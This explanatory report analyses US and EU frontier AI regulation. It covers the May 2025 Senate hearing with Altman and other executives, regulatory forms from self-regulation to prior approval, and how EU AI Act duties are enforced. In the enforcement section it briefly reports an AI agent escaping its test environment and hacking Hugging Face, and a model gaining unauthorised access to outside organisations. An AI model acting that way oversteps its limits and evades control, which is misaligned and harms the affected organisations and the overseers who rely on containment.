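# Industry self-regulation and government standards for frontier AI after the 2025 Senate testimony

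## What the executives told the Senate in May 2025

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. Since about 2023, legislators in the United States and Europe have argued with those companies, and with each other, about what rules the models need. Under self-regulation, the companies write, check and enforce their own rules, and the law imposes no penalty on a company that breaks them. Under government standards, a public authority sets requirements and can enforce them. The strictest form is prior approval, where a company may not release a model until a public authority approves it, as with new medicines.

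Much of the American debate depends on what "standard" means, and people use the word loosely. A technical standard is an agreed written specification of how to build, test or report something. For example, HTTP specifies how web browsers and servers exchange pages. A standard for frontier AI might specify how to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Following a technical standard is voluntary unless a statute or contract requires it.

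The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US Commerce Department agency that studies methods of measurement and publishes standards and guidance that most companies follow by choice. It does not license products. In early 2025 it also housed the AI Safety Institute, an office for testing advanced models. OpenAI and Microsoft both worked with the institute.

On 8 May 2025 the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation questioned four executives about AI. *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the committee's official transcript, covers just over three hours. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD; Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI companies; and Brad Smith, president of Microsoft. Their agreement is a little less significant than it sounds, because a rule about releasing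 models would have affected OpenAI and Microsoft directly but AMD and CoreWeave mainly through their customers.

The executives and senators spent most of the morning discussing electricity, building permits, chips and China. Altman's prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), has one short paragraph on safety. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) notes that he said little about safety compared with his appearance two years earlier, and that the senators were deferential.

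### Cruz and Cantwell

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, argued that Congress should regulate AI as lightly as it had the internet in the 1990s. He said Congress deregulated telecommunications in 1996 and put a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes in 1998. Citing economic figures, he said American technology companies then flourished while Europe regulated and fell behind. He promised a bill that would stop "needless state overregulation" and create a "regulatory sandbox", which would relax some rules so that companies could try out products.

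Besides licensing, he attacked audits, risk assessments and even government guidance documents, which he compared to something out of Orwell. In his view, AI engineers know how to build responsibly without officials telling them how, and supposedly benign rules can stifle innovation too.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, also talked about winning a race with China, but she wanted to win it by setting standards. She argued that shared specifications let everybody build faster, as the internet's protocols had, and give the United States leverage abroad. She proposed a "tech NATO" of five technologically advanced democracies that would set common rules and tell other countries which suppliers to trust.

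Cantwell complained that seven bills had cleared the committee the year before and then stalled. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described two of them. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have created AI testing facilities and authorised NIST's AI Safety Institute to develop standards. The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act would have established, among other things, a formal process for certifying that AI systems meet a standard. So Cruz had some reason to suspect that "standards" covered more than web protocols. But certification need not give a government the power to veto releases, and Cantwell did not ask for that power at the hearing.

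### The exchanges, in order

Cantwell was the first to ask directly about standards, with a yes-or-no question on whether the country needed NIST to set them. Altman answered, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." Su, Intrator and Smith each said yes.

Smith quickly narrowed this apparent split by explaining that standards often begin elsewhere and then go to NIST for adoption. Cantwell agreed, and named the engineers' association IEEE as one of the bodies that do the earlier work. Intrator added that standards give an industry a common vocabulary. Nobody at the table was asking NIST to write rules for AI from scratch. Cantwell's office published its own text of the exchange, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), which has a bracketed insertion that changes the question to whether NIST should "support development of" standards. This version is milder than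 the one in the official transcript and closer to what Smith described.

Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had written a bill with Republican John Thune to put guardrails on the riskiest non-military uses of AI. She asked Altman whether a risk-based approach, with the strictest rules for the most dangerous uses, was the best way to regulate without stifling innovation. He said it made a lot of sense to him. His agreement committed him to very little, because she did not ask who would decide which uses were risky.

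Cruz then said that "standards" is often a "code word for regulations". He cited the European Union and S.B. 1047, a California bill on large AI models that he described as "overwhelmingly defeated". The legislature had passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Whether EU law fits that description is a separate question.

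"I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. He argued that AI systems need computing power, algorithms and data, and that American influence depends on making products the rest of the world wants to use. Rules that hold back any of those inputs, he said, would send customers to competitors. He was also nervous about setting standards too early, but was content for a government body to adopt them and make them "more official" once the industry had worked out what they should be.

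Su and Smith agreed with him, and Smith warned against "preapproval requirements including at state levels". Intrator talked about the friction from a patchwork of rules, which did not quite answer Cruz's question.

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, then said he did not think anyone, even on his side of the room, was proposing European-style preapproval. He asked Altman whether self-regulation was sufficient for now. "No," said Altman. "I think some policy is good." He added that policy could easily go too far, and that he had grown more afraid of this as he learned "how the world works". He compared AI to flying, where passengers want to trust that an aircraft is safe without testing it themselves. The comparison fit poorly with his rejection of prior approval minutes earlier, since a new airliner design needs a federal certificate before it can carry passengers.

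Schatz also asked Smith about labels for AI-generated material. Smith pointed to C2PA, a specification for attaching information to a file about where it came from and who made it. Microsoft and other companies had been promoting it. The executives preferred that industry design standards before any law required them, and C2PA was the hearing's clearest example.

Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked what had gone wrong in Europe. Altman said OpenAI has an in-joke about announcing a great new feature that is "not available in the EU", because models must go through a long process there. He thought users would lose months of access to models that were quite safe. That delay is a real loss to users if the process finds no problems, but Altman did not discuss what it might find.

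John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the best questions about how AI products are checked. He asked how Microsoft evaluates Copilot, its AI assistant, and which independent reviewers it uses. Smith described OpenAI's internal process, then a Deployment Safety Board that the two companies run jointly, then a second board inside Microsoft, along with "red teams" that attack a product to find its faults. He did not name an independent reviewer. Hickenlooper then asked Altman whether voluntary evaluations by qualified outsiders, working to agreed standards, could help validate a company's own tests. Altman said outside testers were already a critical part of OpenAI's process and had found problems its own staff missed. Because Hickenlooper had asked about evaluations done "voluntarily", Altman's answer cannot count as support for a compulsory audit.

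The case for standards came from both parties. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who had worked with Cantwell on one of the stalled bills, asked whether other countries would write their own standards if the United States adopted none. Smith thought they would, and cited privacy as a precedent. Congress never passed a national privacy law, Europe passed two, and most sizeable American companies now follow practices at home that satisfy the European rules. He said acting too soon was a danger, but "you cannot be in the game if you do nothing".

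Altman returned to timing when Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, asked why standards bodies mattered to his company. Altman said a bad standard can set an industry back, so the industry should work out the right one before anyone makes it official. His example was a new protocol, still undiscovered, as important as HTTP. This example helps explain some of the confusion about standards. Companies have good reason to develop a protocol that lets AI systems work together. It is much less clear that they will agree on a demanding test for dangerous capabilities, because they could fail it.

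Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked about differing state laws. Altman said that complying with 50 sets of rules would be "quite bad" and that he would accept a single light-touch federal framework. No witness disagreed. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, raised discrimination by algorithms and objected to Altman's earlier advice that government should respond quickly as problems emerge, because in his view the harms had already emerged. When Klobuchar asked about deepfakes, Smith said that some uses of AI probably ought to be unlawful.

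Cruz closed by asking whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI laws, or some other form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Altman was not sure what a learning period meant but liked the idea of one federal approach. Smith went further and said he wanted the federal government to lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews". He had earlier warned against preapproval, but no senator asked him how a pre-release review would differ from it.

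### What Altman called disastrous

Altman used the word "disastrous" when answering a question about prior approval by the government, as Tech Brew (2025) correctly reported. Some other accounts got this wrong. Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in the summary above the text of *Transcript* that Altman had called it "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. GigaLaw's headline, *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*, applied the word to regulation in general, although the item underneath correctly referred to government approval.

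Altman told Hickenlooper that OpenAI vets its models, meaning it tests them for danger, and that outsiders improve this testing. He rejected a very different process, in which the company must wait for the government's permission. He was partly responsible for the confusion, because his answer strayed into data, chips and infrastructure, and a listener could easily have taken it as a complaint about regulation in general.

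The word drew attention because Altman had proposed a form of prior approval two years before. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government might consider licensing and testing requirements for the most capable models. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Altman said he would create an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences. He would also set safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape into the wild, and require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

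He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for much more powerful future systems, and Senator Jon Ossoff that it should not apply to small companies or open-source developers. He thought the easiest threshold to set was the computing power used to train a model, but he would have preferred one based on what a model can do, such as help create novel biological agents. Even then, not everyone in the industry agreed with him, and Christina Montgomery of IBM told the same hearing that she did not think a new agency was needed.

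Strictly, both statements could be true at once, since a person can favour a narrow licence for a few extremely powerful models and still think a heavy-handed approval process for AI in general would be a disaster. But Altman did not draw that distinction in 2025, though he had a whole morning to do so, and the natural reading is that he had changed his mind. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the political mood. Altman himself told Schatz that he had become more afraid of policy going too far. The two explanations are compatible, and we cannot tell from the transcript how much weight each deserves.

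### Three questions in one

The hearing mixed three separate questions: who writes the rules, who checks whether companies follow them, and whether companies need permission before releasing a model. Cruz moved from standards to prior approval within a single speaking turn, but a government can adopt a testing standard, and even make it compulsory, without having the power to block a model's release. In 2023 Altman wanted an agency to enforce safety standards, independent experts to audit the models, and a licence for the most powerful ones. In 2025 he wanted industry to work out the standards first, welcomed voluntary outside testing, and rejected government approval before release.

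By June 2026, Altman was asking Congress to fund more government testing while still urging it to reject mandatory sign-off, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. In September, he confirmed that the Trump administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model before release under a scheme that was still voluntary, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

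## The forms of regulation between company promises and government licensing

Self-regulation and government standards are two ends of a range, though people often present them as a choice between two options. The range runs from a promise that a company publishes and can drop a month later to a license that an agency must grant before anyone may sell a product. Most regulation of other industries falls in between, as scholars have pointed out for decades. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, complained that the debate between strong regulation and deregulation had been repeated so often that it put policy makers to sleep. *Self-Regulation Versus Command and Control?*, an article on environmental policy, makes much the same complaint.

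Four questions help tell the forms apart: who writes the rule, who checks whether companies comply, who punishes a breach, and whether a company may opt out. These are the usual answers:

| Form | Who writes the rule? | Who checks? | Who punishes a breach? | May a company opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's own policy | The company | The company, and any outsiders it invites | Nobody | Yes, and it can rewrite the policy |
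| Joint industry code | An industry association | The association, hired auditors or nobody | The association, by publicity or expulsion | Yes, by leaving or never joining |
| Voluntary government framework | A government agency, usually after consulting industry | The company | Nobody | Yes |
| Co-regulation | Government sets the duty; industry helps write the details | An industry body, with government oversight | The industry body, then government | Sometimes from the code, but not from the duty |
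| Supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) | The SRO, under an agency's supervision | The SRO, while the agency checks the SRO | The SRO, then the agency | No, unless it leaves the business |
| Legal duty to publish and follow one's own plan | The company, on subjects the law lists | The company, government or outside auditors | Government | No, but it chooses much of the plan |
| Mandatory technical requirements | Government, often adopting an industry specification | Government, approved testers or the company | Government | No |
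| Prior approval | Government | Government, before release | Government, which can also refuse permission | No, unless it stays off the market |

Prior approval differs from mandatory technical requirements mainly in timing, since the company must wait for the result of the check. A company that breaks its own safety policy has broken no safety rule, but it may have broken a law against deception if it misled customers or investors about the policy.

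The table runs only roughly from weak to strong. *Self-Regulation*, an encyclopedia survey (Ogus, 1997), uses two scales, one for how independent the rules are of government and one for their legal force. Whether industry or government wrote a rule is a poor guide to how binding it is. A government agency can issue guidance that no one has to follow, and a private body such as FINRA, which oversees American brokers, can write rules that its members must obey.

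### Acting alone and acting together

The "self" in self-regulation can be one company or a whole industry. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, separates the two, and Bowen (2019) defines industry self-regulation as firms associating voluntarily to control their collective behaviour. A developer's own safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. By Bowen's definition, such a framework is not industry self-regulation, even if every rival has one, because each company can change its own without asking the others.

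A joint code can be firmer than a single company's promise. Ogus explains that customers often cannot judge quality before they buy, so one careless supplier can damage the reputation of the rest, which gives an association a reason to police its members. But the power to do so also lets the members keep out newcomers or write rules that mainly suit themselves.

Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry self-regulation*, thought scholars had been too dismissive of self-regulatory schemes. In their view, economists had concentrated on individuals and largely ignored what groups can do, and regulation theorists had written the schemes off too early. They claim only that industry self-regulation can be effective "at least in some contexts", and they examine outside pressure and the role of the state as well as the industry's own morality. Their paper therefore offers little support for leaving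 an industry alone.

### Private rules with public penalties

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a form of regulation in the middle of the range, which they called enforced self-regulation. The government requires each company to write rules suited to its own business. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak, and public interest groups can comment. The company then sets up its own inspection group, and government inspectors mainly check that this group is independent, efficient and tough. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the regulator and faces criminal liability for failing to do so. The state can punish the company for breaking the approved rules.

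The argument for this arrangement is that companies have more knowledge and staff than regulators do. At an Australian subsidiary of an American drug company where Braithwaite did fieldwork, headquarters normally sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the employees knew in advance. But Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public penalties, because companies that are more capable of regulating themselves are not necessarily more willing to do it. This applies fairly well to AI, since developers know more about their models than any agency does but lose money when they delay a model.

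Co-regulation usually works through an industry association rather than an individual company. Ayres and Braithwaite's example is a code for supermarket checkouts that Australian retailers negotiated with a government commission and consumer groups. A customer who spots a pricing error at the checkout gets the item free, so customers do much of the checking.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a broader family of rules that includes enforced self-regulation. A regulator can intervene when a company plans, when it acts, or when the results appear. A rule about action might require a particular filter, and a rule about results might cap pollution. Management-based regulation applies to planning and requires the company to study its risks and write procedures for controlling them.

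American rules require each meat processor to write its own safety plan. The processor has to identify the points where it can control contamination, set a limit for each one, monitor them, and correct any failure. The Department of Agriculture does not approve the plan in advance, but it can later find the plan inadequate. A company can therefore have a binding duty to plan for safety without needing permission to sell, a possibility that speakers at the Senate hearing mostly passed over.

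Coglianese and Lazer think the approach is most useful where the government cannot easily measure the harm and where companies differ widely or change quickly. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. No instrument can measure the chance that a model will help someone cause a catastrophe, and developers keep changing their methods. But these conditions also make it hard to judge a company's plan. Coglianese and Lazer cite a report by congressional auditors which found that meat inspectors typically lacked the technical expertise to evaluate processors' plans. An AI regulator would probably find developers' plans harder to evaluate.

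### Three hard cases

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, on instructions from Congress. It divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage, which roughly mean assigning responsibility for risks, working out where a system could do harm, testing it, and acting on the results. A company may use some of the framework or none, NIST does not check, and nobody punishes a company for ignoring it. People readily call it a government standard because a government agency wrote it, but on three of the four questions it looks like a company's own policy. That would change if a contract required companies to follow it, or if a statute gave them a legal defence for doing so.

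Some voluntary codes, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, help a company show that it obeys a law. These are harder to place between company promises and government licensing. Ogus describes a similar type, codes that apply by presumption, where a company may do something else if it can show that the alternative meets the law's goal. Such a company can opt out of the code but must still meet the legal duty behind it. How voluntary the code is in practice depends on how hard that is to show. If the regulator demands years of expensive evidence, nearly every company will sign the code.

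The last form is a law that lets a company write its own plan but fines it for ignoring that plan, as California's SB 53 does. This differs from self-regulation because the state punishes breaches, even though the company chooses much of the plan's content. Coglianese and Lazer have a simple model of how companies respond to this kind of law.

In the model, planning costs the company C. Carrying out the plan brings a net gain or loss, M, which the company learns only after planning. P1 is the expected penalty (its size multiplied by the chance of incurring it) for not planning, and P2 is the expected penalty for planning but not following through. Once the company has a plan, it will carry it out only if M is greater than −P2, meaning that any loss from following through is smaller than the expected penalty for not doing so. It will plan only if the outcome it expects from having a plan,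 minus C, is greater than −P1.

Suppose planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change worth $1 million to the company. The expected gain is $100,000, so planning pays if it costs less than that. Now suppose planning also has a 10% chance of revealing a measure that benefits only the public, costs the company $2 million, and becomes compulsory once the regulator knows about it. The expected value falls to 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million, or −$100,000, so the company would not plan unless it had to.

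Fining a developer for breaking its plan can backfire unless the law also requires a plan and specifies what it must contain. With frontier AI, the more likely danger is that a developer writes a plan too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

Massachusetts required users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to follow the plans. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, but "some" could mean only a few projects. The state was also looking for reductions that made economic sense for the companies, and many AI safety measures would not make economic sense for AI developers.

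### Escalating penalties

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted governments to move between forms of regulation rather than settle on one. They drew a pyramid of sanctions that starts with persuasion and rises through warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution and temporary shutdown to permanent loss of a licence. Most enforcement happens at the bottom, where companies cooperate partly because they know harsher sanctions could follow. A second pyramid applies to whole industries. It rises from self-regulation to enforced self-regulation, then to direct government rules with discretionary punishment, and finally to rules with automatic punishment.

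Their argument also reveals a weakness in licensing. An agency whose only effective power is to withdraw a licence may struggle to use it, because the penalty is too drastic for most offences. Their example is taking a television station off the air. Similarly, an AI agency that could only shut down ChatGPT would be very unlikely to do so over a late safety report, and OpenAI would know this. A licensing agency would also need smaller penalties.

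The evidence that strong powers produce cooperation is less clear than the theory suggests. A study of 96 Australian regulators identified a group, which Ayres and Braithwaite call "benign big guns", that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The threat may have been enough, but an agency too timid to act, or too friendly with its industry, would also have hardly ever used its powers. The UK government's research review, *Using behavioural insights in developing alternatives to regulation*, concludes that the threat of state regulation can push firms to regulate themselves, but that monitoring without an explicit threat may improve results more. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, objects instead that scholars reduced the theory to its pyramid and neglected the larger questions about how to regulate capitalist economies.

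### Applying the questions to Altman's sequence

At the 2025 hearing, Altman wanted industry to work out standards first, after which a government body could make them "more official". The outside testing he praised was voluntary, and he did not say who would check compliance with an official standard or what the penalty for a breach would be.

"Official" is also ambiguous, since NIST could publish a standard that companies are free to ignore, or Congress could make the standard compulsory. Altman clearly ruled out only prior approval. His sequence is compatible with a voluntary framework, co-regulation, a supervised self-regulatory organization or mandatory technical requirements.

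Altman also offered no deadline and no fallback if the industry failed to agree, or agreed on something weak. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, the government would then move up the pyramid to a more coercive form of regulation. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal had covered both checking and penalties, although he was answering questions aloud on both occasions rather than drafting a bill.

### How recent papers rate the options for AI

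Researchers have started to compare these arrangements for AI, using quite different criteria. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) compares frameworks from the EU, the United States, China and the engineers' association IEEE. Its coding sheet records whether a framework includes self-regulation, co-regulation or binding law, how many times it mentions each, and how deeply it covers each on a scale of one to five. The sheet separately scores the strength of enforcement methods such as fines and audits. Counting mentions is a reasonable way to compare texts, but it doesn't show whether a framework has auditors to carry out the audits it mentions.

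In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates the technical readiness of twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while people are using them, and considers how each would work under four kinds of governance, including industry self-regulation. For fifteen of the twenty, a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. But Ansari finds that this readiness holds only if the company deploying the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. It is uncertain whether companies would cooperate under self-regulation.

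A second rater scored seven of Ansari's twenty mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Neither figure is very precise with only seven items.

The most direct comparison of institutions is by Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, who rates six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six criteria from political theory:

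- legitimacy, or whether the public could accept the reasons for decisions
- accountability
- corrigibility, or whether outsiders can correct or halt a system
- non-domination, or whether the people affected can contest decisions
- subsidiarity, or whether the lowest level of authority that can do the job does it
- resilience

Voluntary commitments by frontier developers do worst. They fail on four criteria and are strained on corrigibility and subsidiarity. The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical AI is strong on accountability and corrigibility and fails on no criterion. The EU's AI Act is adequate on three criteria and strained on three.

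This ranking is plausible, but Rost devised the framework and did all the rating alone. Rost also acknowledges that six cases cannot show whether the voluntary commitments score badly because the institutions are weak or because the AI is so capable. Some individual ratings are also debatable. Rost rates the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with the developers' consent, as failing on corrigibility because it cannot compel changes. He rates the developers' own commitments as only "strained" because developers can modify their own models. But neither arrangement gives an outsider the power to stop a release, and Rost concedes that a reviewer could reasonably mark the developers as failing too.

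## What an EU-style system requires, and whether it is prior approval

When Cruz asked the executives how harmful it would be to copy the EU's "prior approval" process for AI, none of them questioned whether the EU has one. The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It puts one set of duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models and another on companies that sell AI for sensitive uses such as hiring. Frontier developers mainly face the duties on models. These are easy to confuse with the rules for sensitive uses, which look more like an approval system.

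### Duties on model developers

A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, any company that puts one on the EU market must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training data. The AI Office, part of the Commission (the EU's executive), enforces these rules. The basic duties are mostly paperwork, and a company with a dangerous model could meet all of them.

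The Act has extra requirements for developers whose models pose "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text with definitions, describes this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These developers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the models against cyberattack.

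The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that total in under twelve days. The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before the model exists. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal involved the same trade-off between assessing a model early and understanding it well.

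The EU AI Act doesn't specify how many tests are enough or how much risk is too much. The EU left most of that to a code of practice.

### The Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Hill (2025) reports in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that nearly 1,000 participants contributed. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is meant for models with systemic risk.

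A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and to decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. For each model, it has to look for dangers such as the model helping someone make chemical or biological weapons, or people losing control of the model. It then has to test for these dangers, add safeguards, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and give the AI Office a report on the model. The company itself judges what risk is acceptable, so this is close to the management-based regulation that Coglianese and Lazer describe.

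The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed as of January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Companies that don't sign the code have the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Signing mainly makes it easier to deal with the regulator. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told non-signatories to expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets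 a fine.

Signing the code does not prove that a company has obeyed the law, however. Under the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act, the codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A company gets that presumption by following a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The company is then presumed to meet the legal duties that the standard covers. Until such a standard appears, developers may rely on the code under Article 55, as reproduced in *General-purpose AI models*.

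### The separate rules for high-risk uses

The Act's "high-risk" rules apply to finished AI systems rather than to the models inside them. They cover listed sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI used as a safety component in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The seller must meet requirements that include risk management, data quality and human oversight. Before selling the system, the seller must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets those requirements.

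For most of the listed uses, the seller can do this check itself, but biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can need a check by a notified body, an outside testing organisation that a government has designated. For products, existing product safety law determines who does the check. Where that law allows self-assessment, manufacturers may still use it if they follow harmonised standards that cover all of the Act's requirements.

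Companies do not have to follow these high-risk rules yet. The rules were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products. EU legislators said this was mainly because the standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the system were late. They also acknowledged a compliance burden "heavier than expected".

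The EU set a legal duty before engineers had written the standards for meeting it, and then had to postpone the duty, which gives some support to Altman's argument about timing. But this doesn't show that the standards would have arrived sooner without a law, since the standards bodies missed the deadline they were given.

The Omnibus did not change the duties on frontier models or the fines for breaking them. But it put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which adds to the workload of an already understaffed office.

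### From training to release

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, an American developer that plans to train a frontier model and sell it in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the computing threshold, which could be before training starts. The developer may argue that the model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission may reject the argument. If the developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can itself classify the model and fine the developer. But the developer does not have to wait for a reply before it starts training.

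While the developer trains and tests the model, the AI Office will probably start with discussions about how the company handles risk, which the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. If these are not enough, the Office can formally demand documents and information. Ignoring a demand or answering it misleadingly can lead to a fine.

Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can also evaluate the model if the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It may bring in independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did.

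It is not completely clear how early the Commission can use these powers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so a developer might contest a demand made before then.

When the model is ready, the developer finishes its documentation, publishes the training summary, and releases the model without applying for permission. But if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and, on a first look at the evidence, the developer appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market.

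After release, the developer must report serious incidents. Companies that build on its model can complain to the European Commission if they think the developer has broken the rules. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then request that the developer comply, reduce a risk that an evaluation has uncovered, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The developer can also offer its own commitments on systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding.

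The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the imagined developer, the maximum is 3% of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. Article 101 applies the same 3% cap to companies that withhold information or access, although Christoph describes a lower cap of 1% for them. Before fining a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

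The maximum fine of $1.5 billion is about eleven days of this developer's revenue. If the developer thought it had a 10% chance of paying the maximum, the expected penalty would be $150 million, or roughly one day's revenue. A company that expected to gain more than that by releasing a model early might take the risk. The power to withdraw a model from the European market is probably the stronger deterrent, at least for a company with many European customers.

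### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on sale when the duties began, Hill says enforcement starts a year later. Days before the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

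The AI Office began by sending providers formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August and notes that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that more than 30 companies received requests and gives the date as 1 September. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right, since his firm represents model developers in their dealings with the Office.

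The AI Office also had two serious incidents to deal with. During the summer, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

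On 11 September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By mid-October, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews's original report.

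Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The exemption for testing before release may be part of the problem, at least in OpenAI's case. None of these accounts mentions a fine, a forced evaluation or a withdrawn model. So far the Office has stayed near the bottom of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, while threatening to move higher.

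Companies' opinions of the burden vary, and they have published few figures to support them. When xAI signed the safety chapter, it said the chapter promoted safety but called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed the whole code but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration also criticised the code. Mätzler found supervision "very cooperative" before August 2026, but thought the first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", were harder to answer than the title suggested.

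### Whether this is prior approval

New medicines are the standard example of prior approval. In the United States, a drug company runs clinical trials, sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and waits for approval. Selling the drug before then is illegal, even if it turns out to be safe. New types of airliner go through a similar process.

The AI Act does not require prior approval for frontier models, in the sense that a developer can release one even if the AI Office never reviews it. A drug, by contrast, stays off the market until the FDA approves it. Developers use the notice about computing power to inform the Commission that a model is coming, not to apply for approval.

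The American system for cars is a closer comparison. Carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator can test the vehicles and order a recall afterwards.

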